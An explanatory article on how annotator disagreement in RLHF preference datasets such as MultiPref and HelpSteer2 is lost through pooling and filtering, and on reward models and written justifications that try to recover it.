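# Using annotators' written reasons to model disagreement in preference data

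## What a preference label records and what pooling removes

Companies tune AI chatbots partly by paying annotators to read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. They then train the chatbot to produce more answers like the ones the annotators chose. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Annotators often disagree about which answer is better, and a split vote is hard to interpret. Those in the minority may hold different values, may have misread one of the answers, may have pictured a different person asking, or may have clicked through without reading. Some datasets include annotators' written reasons for their choices. Researchers have begun to use these reasons to work out why annotators disagree, and to train models that serve people whom the majority outvotes.

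A preference label records one annotator's choice between two responses, and methods of collecting it vary. In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs, four annotators compared each pair and either called a tie or marked one response as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored the helpfulness of each response in a pair from 1 to 5 instead of picking a winner. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the difference between the two scores as a preference.

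When several people label the same pair, developers usually pool the labels into one by majority vote or averaging. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, point out that the major public preference datasets either used a single annotator per item or published a single consensus label. Both practices leave out a good deal of information, since annotators disagreed on over 30% of the pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

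### From votes to rewards

A reward model stands between the annotators and the chatbot. It is usually a language model with one extra output: it takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. The developer then trains the chatbot to write responses that earn high rewards. To fit the reward model, most developers assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

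$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, the model predicts a 50% chance that an annotator chooses either one. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding 5 to every reward would not change the predictions, so a reward is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

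Suppose ten annotators compare A and B, and seven choose A. The best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, because the formula then returns 0.7. If the developer takes a majority vote first, the three votes for B are discarded and the pair is recorded simply as a win for A. A larger gap then always fits that pair better, so only the other pairs and any penalty the developer puts on large rewards limit its size.

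Keeping every annotator's label does little to help a reward model distinguish pairs that divide annotators from pairs they agree on. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref, one with pooled labels and one with all the individual labels. On pairs where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, the pooled-label model gave that choice a 79% chance of being preferred on average, and the individual-label model gave it 67%. Training on individual labels lowered the model's confidence overall, but both models favoured one response about as strongly on pairs that had divided annotators as on pairs where they agreed.

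### Two populations with the same vote

A reward gap of 0.85 can come from very different populations. In one, all ten annotators are alike, and each chooses A 70% of the time, depending on mood or on which sentence they notice. In another, seven people always choose A and three always choose B. Both average seven votes to three, so both produce the same reward gap. Recruiting another thousand annotators for one vote each would not show which population produced it.

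Asking the same people twice would distinguish a population in which each person picks A 70% of the time from one in which 70% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B. If repeat answers are independent, 42% of people in the first population would change their answer (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), while no one in the second would.

Real annotators fall somewhere between the two populations above. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies whether people like chatbot answers that draw on their personal information. Ten participants judged the same response pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called a response "much" better, and 58.6% of the time in the 29 comparisons where they had called it "slightly" better. Annotators in the first population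 would repeat their choice 58% of the time, so the slight preferences behaved almost like weighted coin flips, although 29 comparisons are too few to support a firm conclusion.

How often people change their own answers varies by task. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked over 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the cases across sessions. People changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers redo four language-labelling tasks after two weeks. The workers matched their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time. The researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so this probably understates consistency on ordinary material.

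Asking annotators the same question again is expensive because the developer pays for each judgment twice and has to bring people back. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on pairs of chatbot answers, the January 2024 dataset held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each (Aiyer and Shao, 2026, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*).

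Asking annotators the same question again also cannot show whether they interpret it the same way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while a colleague takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Both would give stable answers on a retest, so their disagreement would look like a difference in values even though they are answering different questions.

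A written reason might reveal this the first time, and it takes only a sentence or two of typing. It can also reveal differences between annotators who chose the same label. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their answers. In about 13% of the data, people gave the same label based on different readings of the text.

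### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers often report how far annotators agree, and the raw percentage can mislead, because people who answer at random still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the agreement observed and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. We can calculate it for the two populations by treating everyone's first answers as one rater and their second answers as another. Each rater chooses A 70% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. People in the first population agree with themselves 58% of the time, so kappa is 0. In the second population they always agree with themselves, so kappa is 1.

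Kappa can be low even when annotators almost always agree, if nearly all their answers fall in one category. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use what it has stored about a user, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test materials. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, so kappa was exactly 0.

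A low kappa does not show why annotators disagreed. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) lists task ambiguity, several valid interpretations and inconsistent annotators as possible explanations. Between-annotator agreement is low in both MultiPref (0.268) and HelpSteer2 (0.389), measured with a weighted kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones.

### Measuring who is left out

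A model that always predicts A is right 70% of the time in both populations. In the first, no model can do better, and accuracy is 70% for every annotator. In the second, the model is always right for seven people and always wrong for the other three, while a model with access to each person's past choices could reach 100%. Because overall accuracy is the same in both cases, researchers who care about minority views use several other measures.

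Per-annotator accuracy scores the model separately on each person's labels. The average can be high even when some scores are low, and the lowest scores matter more here. Accuracy on dissenting labels counts only the labels that differ from the majority label on the same item. Worst-group accuracy sorts annotators into groups, such as by country or voting pattern, and reports the lowest group score. The result depends on how the annotators are grouped. If the three dissenters live in three different countries, grouping by country may miss them altogether.

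The remaining measure is fit to the distribution of labels, meaning how closely the predicted split of votes matches the actual one. Xu and colleagues call this "pluralism fidelity" and suggest standard distance measures such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They also propose "minority regret", which is how much worse off a minority is than it would be with a model built for it. Calculating minority regret requires an estimate of how much people value each outcome, which labels seldom provide.

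Here is how four models score on the second population, taking the seven and the three as the groups:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Lowest annotator | Dissenting labels | Worst group | Error in predicted share for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts A, with certainty | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30 points |
| Gives A a 70% chance for everyone | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Always predicts B, with certainty | 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 70 points |
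| Predicts each person's own choice | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The second row is the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit on all ten votes. It describes the population exactly but still ranks A first for everybody, including the three who prefer B. The third row shows that a model can score 100% on dissenting labels by always predicting the option the majority rejected, so that figure needs accuracy on majority labels beside it. In the first population, a vote for B is also a dissenting label, but it does not come from a minority who prefer B, so a model can fail to predict it without serving anyone worse.

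### Hidden context and the Borda count

The three people who prefer B may be reacting to hidden context, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define in *Distributional Preference Learning* as any information that affects the annotations but is not an input to the reward model. One example is the annotator's identity, since developers normally combine labels anonymously. Others are the day of the week, a lapse of concentration, or the instruction the annotator was following, if the dataset mixes labels made under different instructions.

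In their notation, a response *a* has utility u(a, z), where *z* is the hidden context. The fitted reward can depend only on *a*, so training has to average over *z* in some way. They prove that, when the comparisons cover all pairs of responses evenly, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, an old voting rule that scores a candidate by the share of head-to-head comparisons it wins across all voters and rivals.

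The Borda count matches the majority vote when there are only two responses, but the two can differ when there are more. Suppose seven people rank five responses A, B, C, D, E and three rank them B, C, D, E, A. Seven of the ten prefer A to B, but A wins 70% of its comparisons and B wins 82.5%, because the seven put B second and the three put it first. The fitted reward therefore ranks B first. Removing C, D and E from the dataset puts A first, although nobody's preferences have changed. A developer who adds weak responses to the pool can unintentionally change which response ranks first.

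The Borda count uses only rankings, so it ignores how much people care. Suppose seven people each gain 1 from getting A instead of B, while three each lose 10. The average effect of A is (7 − 30)/10, a loss of 2.3 per person, but A wins the vote seven to three. The vote would be the same if the three each lost 0.1 or 1,000.

Noisy choices help only a little, even though people with strong preferences waver less. If each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the seven pick A 73% of the time and the three almost never do, so A still wins about 51% of the votes. The formula's curve flattens at both ends, so once someone is nearly certain to vote against A, disliking it more barely changes the result. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the single reward model fitted to such pooled votes as the utility function of a "mythical" user, and show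 that the response it favours can be poor for real users on average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises American high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns from their votes to leave the grant out, which spares them a little reading but may keep low-income students from getting a college education.

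The same paper proves that the fitted rewards do rank responses by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. Ordinary slips may come close to meeting that condition, but the Pell Grant case clearly does not. In general, the paper shows, no method can recover average utility from comparisons with hidden context, however many comparisons it receives. Average utility is also not always the better target, since a rule that responds to intensity can end up catering to whoever holds the most extreme views.

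Richer labels can recover some of the lost information about strength of preference. Aiyer and Shao prove that repeated comparisons by the same person on the same task are enough to rank AI models by average utility, and that the number of repeats needed grows only slowly as the differences between the models shrink. MultiPref's "significantly" and "slightly" labels are easier to collect, but one person's "significantly" may not match another's. Differences in attention make both kinds of data harder to interpret. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), when a developer does not know how closely annotators were reading, their choices reveal only the product of attention and strength of preference, so a strong preference from a distracted annotator can look the same as a weak one from a careful annotator.

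Developers can detect hidden context without asking annotators for reasons. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that return a range of plausible scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested these on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the share of variation that the text explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but it dropped to 0.53 when the researchers mixed the two without marking which was which. A developer can infer from such a drop that something is missing, but not what it is.

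### Four readings of one dissenting vote

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to stop her neighbour feeding her cat. Response A is a stern letter to put through the neighbour's door. Response B is shorter and suggests a friendly chat, plus a collar tag asking people not to feed the cat. Seven annotators choose A and three choose B. One of the three might have written any of the following reasons.

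An annotator who writes "I wouldn't threaten a neighbour over a cat" has understood both responses and values good relations more than quick results. The developer should keep this label. Collecting more votes will help the developer measure how common the view is but won't eliminate it, and someone has to decide whether the chatbot should follow the majority, adapt to the user or offer both approaches.

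When an annotator writes "A tells her to call the police" and A doesn't, the developer should show the annotator the letter again and ask for a fresh judgment, or drop the label if that is impossible. If several people make the same mistake, the layout or the instructions are probably at fault and should be fixed. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise recommend improving the question when annotators understand "helpful" differently, and keeping personalised models for real differences in values.

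One annotator wrote, "The neighbour is probably old and lonely, so a letter would be cruel." Nothing in the prompt says how old the neighbour is. If this annotator had pictured the same neighbour as the other seven, the annotator might have voted with them. The developer should write the missing fact into the prompt and collect labels on both versions, so that the reward model can learn when each response is better. The developer could also train the chatbot to ask about the neighbour.

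An annotator might choose response B and give only "More detailed" as the reason, even though B is shorter and the phrase would fit almost any pair. One careless comment proves little, so the developer should look at the rest of that person's work. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) included pairs of identical responses to catch careless annotators, and repeated other pairs after a long delay with the order reversed. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of its 972 main judgments for reasons that included failed attention checks. If the annotator does badly on checks like these, the developer can exclude their labels or give them less weight.

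The reasons about threats and about the lonely neighbour are both valid grounds for choosing B. Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for this kind of disagreement in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022). The labels based on the phantom police call and the empty comment are annotation errors, meaning labels given for invalid reasons. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tests this distinction in practice.

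Some votes fit none of the four, because the person has no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who had rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They argue that inattention doesn't explain all such cases, since people who pass attention checks are inconsistent too. Removing inconsistent annotators may also remove more than noise. In a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them produces a better reward model.

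Working out why annotators disagree without asking them is harder than the cat example suggests. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that stable disagreement suggests subjectivity and unstable disagreement suggests ambiguity or difficulty. To check, two postdoctoral researchers in the field labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their agreement with each other ranged from a kappa of 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, and the labels they settled on did not explain how consistent the crowdworkers had been. The two researchers had only the items and the instructions, and nobody had asked the crowdworkers for their reasons.

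## HelpSteer2 and MultiPref: disagreement without reasons, and reasons without disagreement

HelpSteer2 and MultiPref are useful for studying disagreement because several people judged each pair of responses. The Allen Institute for AI released MultiPref, whose 189 annotators came from the survey platform Prolific and judged about 225 pairs each. NVIDIA built HelpSteer2 with roughly 1,000 crowdworkers in the United States and released it so that companies could train reward models without the restrictions on data from commercial chatbots (Wang, Dong et al., 2024).

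The original public version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement. Zhang and colleagues put those pairs back, released each annotator's label for both HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, and read the prompts and responses to try to work out why annotators had disagreed.

### When a pair counts as diverging

A MultiPref pair diverges if annotators chose different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. If two annotators slightly prefer a long answer and two slightly prefer a short one, the pair does not diverge. It would if one of the four significantly preferred the short answer. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues treat a difference of one point between the two scores as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one.

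By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, so a larger share of HelpSteer2's diverging pairs are sharp conflicts.

The HelpSteer2 figure probably misses some disagreement, because a person can give both responses a 3 and still prefer one. NVIDIA asked the HelpSteer2 annotators to choose between the responses as well as score them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose two responses had the same helpfulness score.

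### Ten causes, inferred from the responses

Zhang and colleagues drew up their list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they agreed. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to about 160%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% | The responses follow different valid readings of the prompt |
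| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | Amount of detail, explanation or examples |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Use of lists, headings or paragraphs |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Style, mostly in creative writing |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | How much knowledge the response assumes |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | Whether a safety concern justifies holding back |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Whether the chatbot should say it cannot do the task |
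| Comply or refuse | 5% | 4% | One response helps and the other declines |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | Both decline, in different ways |
| Errors | 14% | 24% | One or both responses contain mistakes |

One HelpSteer2 prompt was an instruction to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the chatbot introduced itself as a server designed to be robust and scalable. In the other, it printed only a command prompt. Both are reasonable ways to follow the instruction. A MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift and got one answer of 356 words and another of 53.

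Several of these causes match the possible explanations for a dissenting vote in the cat example. Underspecified tasks and complexity involve hidden context, since annotators have to guess what the user wants and how much the user knows. Disagreements over refusals often involve values. Verbosity, format and aesthetic taste are milder preferences, and they are by far the most common group.

The "errors" row refers to mistakes in the responses, such as an invented fact, not to annotation errors. If one annotator spots an invented fact and another misses it, the second has made an annotation error. If both spot it but one thinks it hardly matters, both labels are valid. The coders put both cases in this row.

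Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified prompts influence over 75% of the disagreements. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than for the estimate, because nobody asked the annotators why they made their choices.

The coders agreed moderately well. Cohen's kappa, counting two coders as agreeing only when they picked exactly the same set of causes, was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gives credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 on MultiPref and 0.62 on HelpSteer2. This agreement shows that the three researchers tend to notice the same features when they read a pair, but not that those features made the annotators choose differently.

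The coders also studied only diverging pairs, which makes the shares hard to interpret as causes. If one response were much longer than the other in 40% of all MultiPref pairs, coders would find a length difference in about 40% of the diverging pairs even if length had nothing to do with the disagreement. Verbosity would look like a real cause if coders also examined a sample of pairs on which annotators agreed and found it much less often there.

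The list doesn't include carelessness, which would be hard to add. If an annotator clicked at random on the necklace question, a coder would see two answers that differ greatly in length and would reasonably record "verbosity" as the reason for the disagreement. A coder using this method can find a sensible explanation for almost any split vote, so the results provide little evidence about how many of the votes were sensible.

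The shares also depend on the prompts. Disagreements between two kinds of refusal make up 20% of the MultiPref sample and none of the HelpSteer2 sample. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests, while NVIDIA removed unsafe material from HelpSteer2. The two groups of annotators may have held the same range of views about refusals, but only the MultiPref annotators had many chances to express them.

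The coding does establish that reasonable grounds for disagreement exist in most diverging pairs, which casts doubt on the usual practice of treating the minority's labels as noise. A developer would need the annotators' own reasons to find out which dissenting labels rest on those grounds.

### Reward models that predict disagreement

Labels alone can still help a developer find the pairs that divide people. Zhang and colleagues trained several kinds of reward model on each dataset and tested them on 500 pairs held back from training. All the models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta.

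Besides the Bradley-Terry models described earlier, they trained regression models for HelpSteer2, which predict a response's helpfulness score directly. A regression model trained on pooled scores rated the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner. The gap fell only to 1.22 on diverging pairs, and was slightly larger, at 1.34, when the conflict was sharper, with significant preferences on both sides.

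Their first alternative predicts two numbers for each response, a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ. The standard deviation stands for how much people differ over the response. If both rewards follow a normal distribution, so does the difference between them:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

The correlation ρ reflects that someone who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other. During training, Zhang and colleagues made ρ proportional to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie.

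They then divide the range of possible differences into labels. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and one above 1.5 as a significant preference for A. The cut-offs for B are the same, but negative. Each label's predicted probability is the area under the curve between its cut-offs, and training fits these probabilities to the annotators' actual split.

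Suppose that in each of two pairs, both responses have the same mean reward. In the first pair, the difference in reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the model predicts that 68% of people will call a tie and almost nobody will significantly prefer either response. In the second, the standard deviation is 2, and the model predicts 20% ties, with 23% of people significantly preferring A and 23% significantly preferring B. A Bradley-Terry model could not distinguish the two pairs, because it would give both a reward gap of zero.

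The second alternative is a classifier that predicts what share of annotators will give a response each score from 1 to 5. It works only for HelpSteer2 because it requires those scores. To rank two responses, it compares their expected scores. To find divisive responses, it multiplies the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s. The product is high only when the classifier predicts many of both, so it can miss a response that splits annotators between 2 and 4.

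Zhang and colleagues report two measures. Preference accuracy is the share of individual labels that the model's ranking matches. Its ceiling is well below 100%, because no ranking can match more than three of four labels when annotators split three to one. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is here the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen pair with significantly diverging preferences as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair without them. Guessing gives 0.5. For models that output a single reward per response, they treated a small gap between the two responses' rewards as a prediction of disagreement.

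| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, pooled labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Regression, pooled scores | – | – | 0.669 | 0.488 |
| Regression, all scores | – | – | 0.675 | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance, earlier method | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
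| Mean and variance, new method | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Five-way classifier | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The single-reward models all do slightly worse than guessing at finding divisive pairs, and training on every annotator's label does not fix this. The new mean-and-variance model raises AUROC on MultiPref from 0.458 to 0.615 and matches the Bradley-Terry models on accuracy. The earlier method in the table, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, does worse on both measures, possibly because it ignores ties and does not distinguish slight from significant preferences.

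A model using written reasons has to beat these figures, which leave plenty of room for improvement. An AUROC of 0.615 means that the model gets about 38 in every 100 comparisons wrong. High variance also does not show who disagrees or why, or whether the disagreement comes from a stable minority or from people who waver. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on all labels together, so their results do not show whether the new models serve dissenting annotators any better.

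A rough detector of divisive prompts is still useful. Zhang and colleagues used the classifier to check WildBench, a benchmark in which an LLM judge scores chatbots on real users' requests. They read the 50 prompts that the classifier rated most divisive. In 21 of these, some chatbots complied with the request and others refused, and the judge always favoured the ones that complied. Another eight prompts were underspecified. In six of those, a chatbot asked the user what they meant, and it lost in five of them.

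Asking the user is one sensible response to hidden context, so a benchmark that penalizes it gives developers a reason to train models not to ask. LLM judges also pick a winner about as often when annotators diverge (73.8% of such pairs on MultiPref, with a widely used judging prompt) as when they agree (73.1%).

### Keeping or pooling the labels

If a developer has several labels for each item, the simplest way to respect disagreement is to train on all of them. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, compared this with four ways of reducing the labels to one. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Each response got about three ratings per question on a five-point scale. Raters gave different scores 85.3% of the time, counting even one-point differences.

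The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Training on every rating lowered the models' toxicity scores by 0.242 on average. Averaging the ratings lowered them by 0.229, a majority vote by 0.158, and using only the first person's rating by 0.146. Keeping only the items on which everyone agreed lowered them by 0.039.

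Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping all ratings worked about 53% better than majority voting, and argue that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging the ratings did about as well as keeping them all, even though it also reduces them to a single label. If three people rate a response 1, 1 and 5, the majority vote is 1 and the 5 has no effect. The average is 2.33, which rounds to 2, so the 5 changes the label, although the label no longer shows that anyone disagreed. The benefit may come from letting a strong objection influence the label, which does not require keeping the ratings separate.

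A simpler explanation for the poor result with full consensus is that the rule leaves little training data. If raters differ on about 85% of items, only about 260 of the 1,761 responses remain.

Ali and colleagues also measured toxicity rather than the representation of minorities. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the trained models' answers, and its grades agreed with human experts' 85% of the time. Less toxic answers may please the raters who had objected to toxic ones, but the researchers did not ask the dissenting raters whether the new answers suited them.

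A developer also cannot rely on demographic groups to identify who disagrees. Men in the study rated the same responses as 18% less toxic than women did, but raters of the same gender also disagreed a good deal with each other. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.38 within each gender, and it ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 within the political and ethnic groups.

Many older datasets have only one label per pair, so they don't record disagreement. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried using synthetic votes instead. They asked a language model to judge each training pair ten times, with some randomness in its answers, and turned the votes into a margin. Five votes each way give a margin of 0, eight to two gives 0.6, and a unanimous vote gives 1. During training, the reward model has to separate the two responses' scores by more when the synthetic vote is lopsided.

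Their test set had 150 pairs. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response, and the researchers compared the reward model's predictions with the average estimate. The margin raised the correlation from 0.572 to 0.626 on prompts with several good answers, but made almost no difference on prompts with a single correct answer. The gain is small, and both the predictions and the estimates are guesses about a population that nobody had surveyed. A language model may also be uncertain between two answers for reasons unrelated to disagreement among people.

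### How filtering removed the dissenters

After scoring the two responses, the HelpSteer2 annotators picked the better one on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better) and wrote down their reasons. The scale had no zero, so they could not call a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid. Wang and colleagues say *HelpSteer2-Preference* is, to their knowledge, the first open general-purpose preference dataset with human-written justifications.

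These reasons could be used to test the ten causes that Zhang and colleagues inferred. For example, the coders' label "verbosity" would have some support if the annotators on a diverging pair wrote about length, but not if the reasons showed that one of them had misunderstood the prompt.

NVIDIA's instructions would complicate that test. The company told annotators to prioritise how well a response followed the prompt, then its correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order, and to penalise unnecessary length. Annotators who followed these instructions applied the company's priorities in place of some of their own. When one annotator writes that a response is too long and another praises its detail, they may have different tastes or may have interpreted "unnecessary" differently.

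A bigger obstacle is that Wang and colleagues filtered out most of the disagreement to get a clean training signal. For each pair, they kept the three preferences closest to one another. If those three still spanned more than two points, they dropped the pair, which removed 10% of the total. For the remaining pairs, they averaged the three preferences and rounded to the nearest whole number. They left the 22% of these pairs that rounded to zero out of training.

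Here is what happens to four pairs under these rules. The second is Wang and colleagues' own example.

| Annotators' preferences | Three kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −3, −2, 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 | Response 2 is better |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | Dropped, because the three span four points |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | Rounds to zero, so left out of training |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | Response 2 is better |

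In the first row, two people out of five thought response 1 was clearly better, but their judgments don't appear in the training data. There, this pair looks the same as the last one, where everyone agreed.

The rules leave no pair in the training data on which the kept annotators chose different responses, so any remaining disagreement is about how much better the chosen response is. Two opposite preferences can be within two points of each other only if they are −1 and 1, since −1 and 2 are three points apart. Three preferences that mix −1s and 1s average either −0.33 or 0.33, and both round to zero, so the rules drop the pair.

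The weighted kappa rose from 0.489 in the raw preferences to 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after the last. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of reliable data. But measuring agreement only among the three closest answers would raise kappa even if people had answered at random, so the raw figure of 0.489 is a better guide to how much the annotators agreed.

The following year, NVIDIA used nearly the same procedure for a larger dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). It contains preferences on more than 40,000 pairs from over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, and covers general requests, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. Annotators justified each choice in one or two sentences totalling 10 to 50 words. The final weighted kappa was 0.890.

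The researchers again kept the three closest preferences and dropped pairs on which these spanned more than two points. They explain that such a spread suggests either that the task was "overly subjective", which is human label variation, or that annotators had missed something important, which is annotation error. The sentence or two that the annotators had just written might have shown which it was. The preferences are also averaged in the same way. Pairs that average to zero stay in the public dataset, but Wang and colleagues leave them out when they train reward models.

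*HelpSteer3-Preference* also reports that the strength of annotators' preferences differed between the companies that hired them. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, supplied the annotators for the general, science and programming tasks, and they mostly judged one response "better" than the other. Translated, a translation company, supplied the annotators for the other languages, and their judgments clustered around zero, meaning no preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its workers to give firmer verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced responses of more similar quality. If the first explanation is right, a rule based on the spread of preferences will treat the same underlying disagreement differently depending on who hired the annotators.

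### What happened when models learned from the justifications

Filtered reasons might still teach a reward model what people value. Wang and colleagues tested this in *HelpSteer2-Preference* with a model they call a pairwise justifier, which reads a prompt and both responses, writes a comparison in the style of the human justifications, and then states which response is better. They compared it with models that return only a score for each response. All the models started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested them on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 prompts, each with one response marked as correct.

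| Model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Llama model with no further training | 84.0 |
| Pairwise, one justification per pair | 86.1 |
| Pairwise, up to three justifications per pair | 88.1 |
| Pairwise, label only | 90.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, standard | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Best scoring model | 94.1 |

The justifier finished six points behind the best scoring model, but most of that gap has little to do with the reasons. The best model was also trained on the helpfulness ratings, with more weight on strong preferences, and a final step pushed its parameters further in the direction training had already moved them. The fairest comparison is with the pairwise model trained on labels alone, which scored 90.0 to the justifier's 88.1, so adding the justifications lowered the score by about two points.

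Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn why one response is better more effectively on its own than by imitating people's explanations. Another possibility is that the method trained the model on every word of the justification, when only the last few words decide the score. The reasons still had some value, since training on up to three per pair beat training on one. Most of that gain came on prompts where both responses were fairly good. Wang and colleagues caution that they had only about 6,600 pairs with free-form text, and that a larger or more structured dataset might give a different result.

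By 2025, reward models that write a critique of a response before scoring it were doing better. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained these generative reward models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, instead of plain imitation. The best of them scored 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, two newer tests of reward models, compared with 82.4% and 73.7% for the best Bradley-Terry models. Averaging over 32 critiques raised the generative models' scores to 85.5% and 78.6%.

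Wang and colleagues credit the improvement to writing a critique first, but the two kinds of model also had different starting points. The generative method failed when they began with the Llama model they had used for Bradley-Terry training, and worked only with one that already reasoned at length before answering. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the annotators' justifications, because it compares models that write critiques with models that don't. Each critique takes over 100 times as much computing power as a Bradley-Terry score, which makes the models that write them impractical for most chatbot training.

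None of the three benchmarks can measure how a reward model treats dissenting annotators, because each item has one response marked as right. RM-Bench, for example, creates the bad answer by inserting a mistake into a good one. A model could get every item right and still wrongly predict the preference of every annotator who chose the shorter answer about necklaces.

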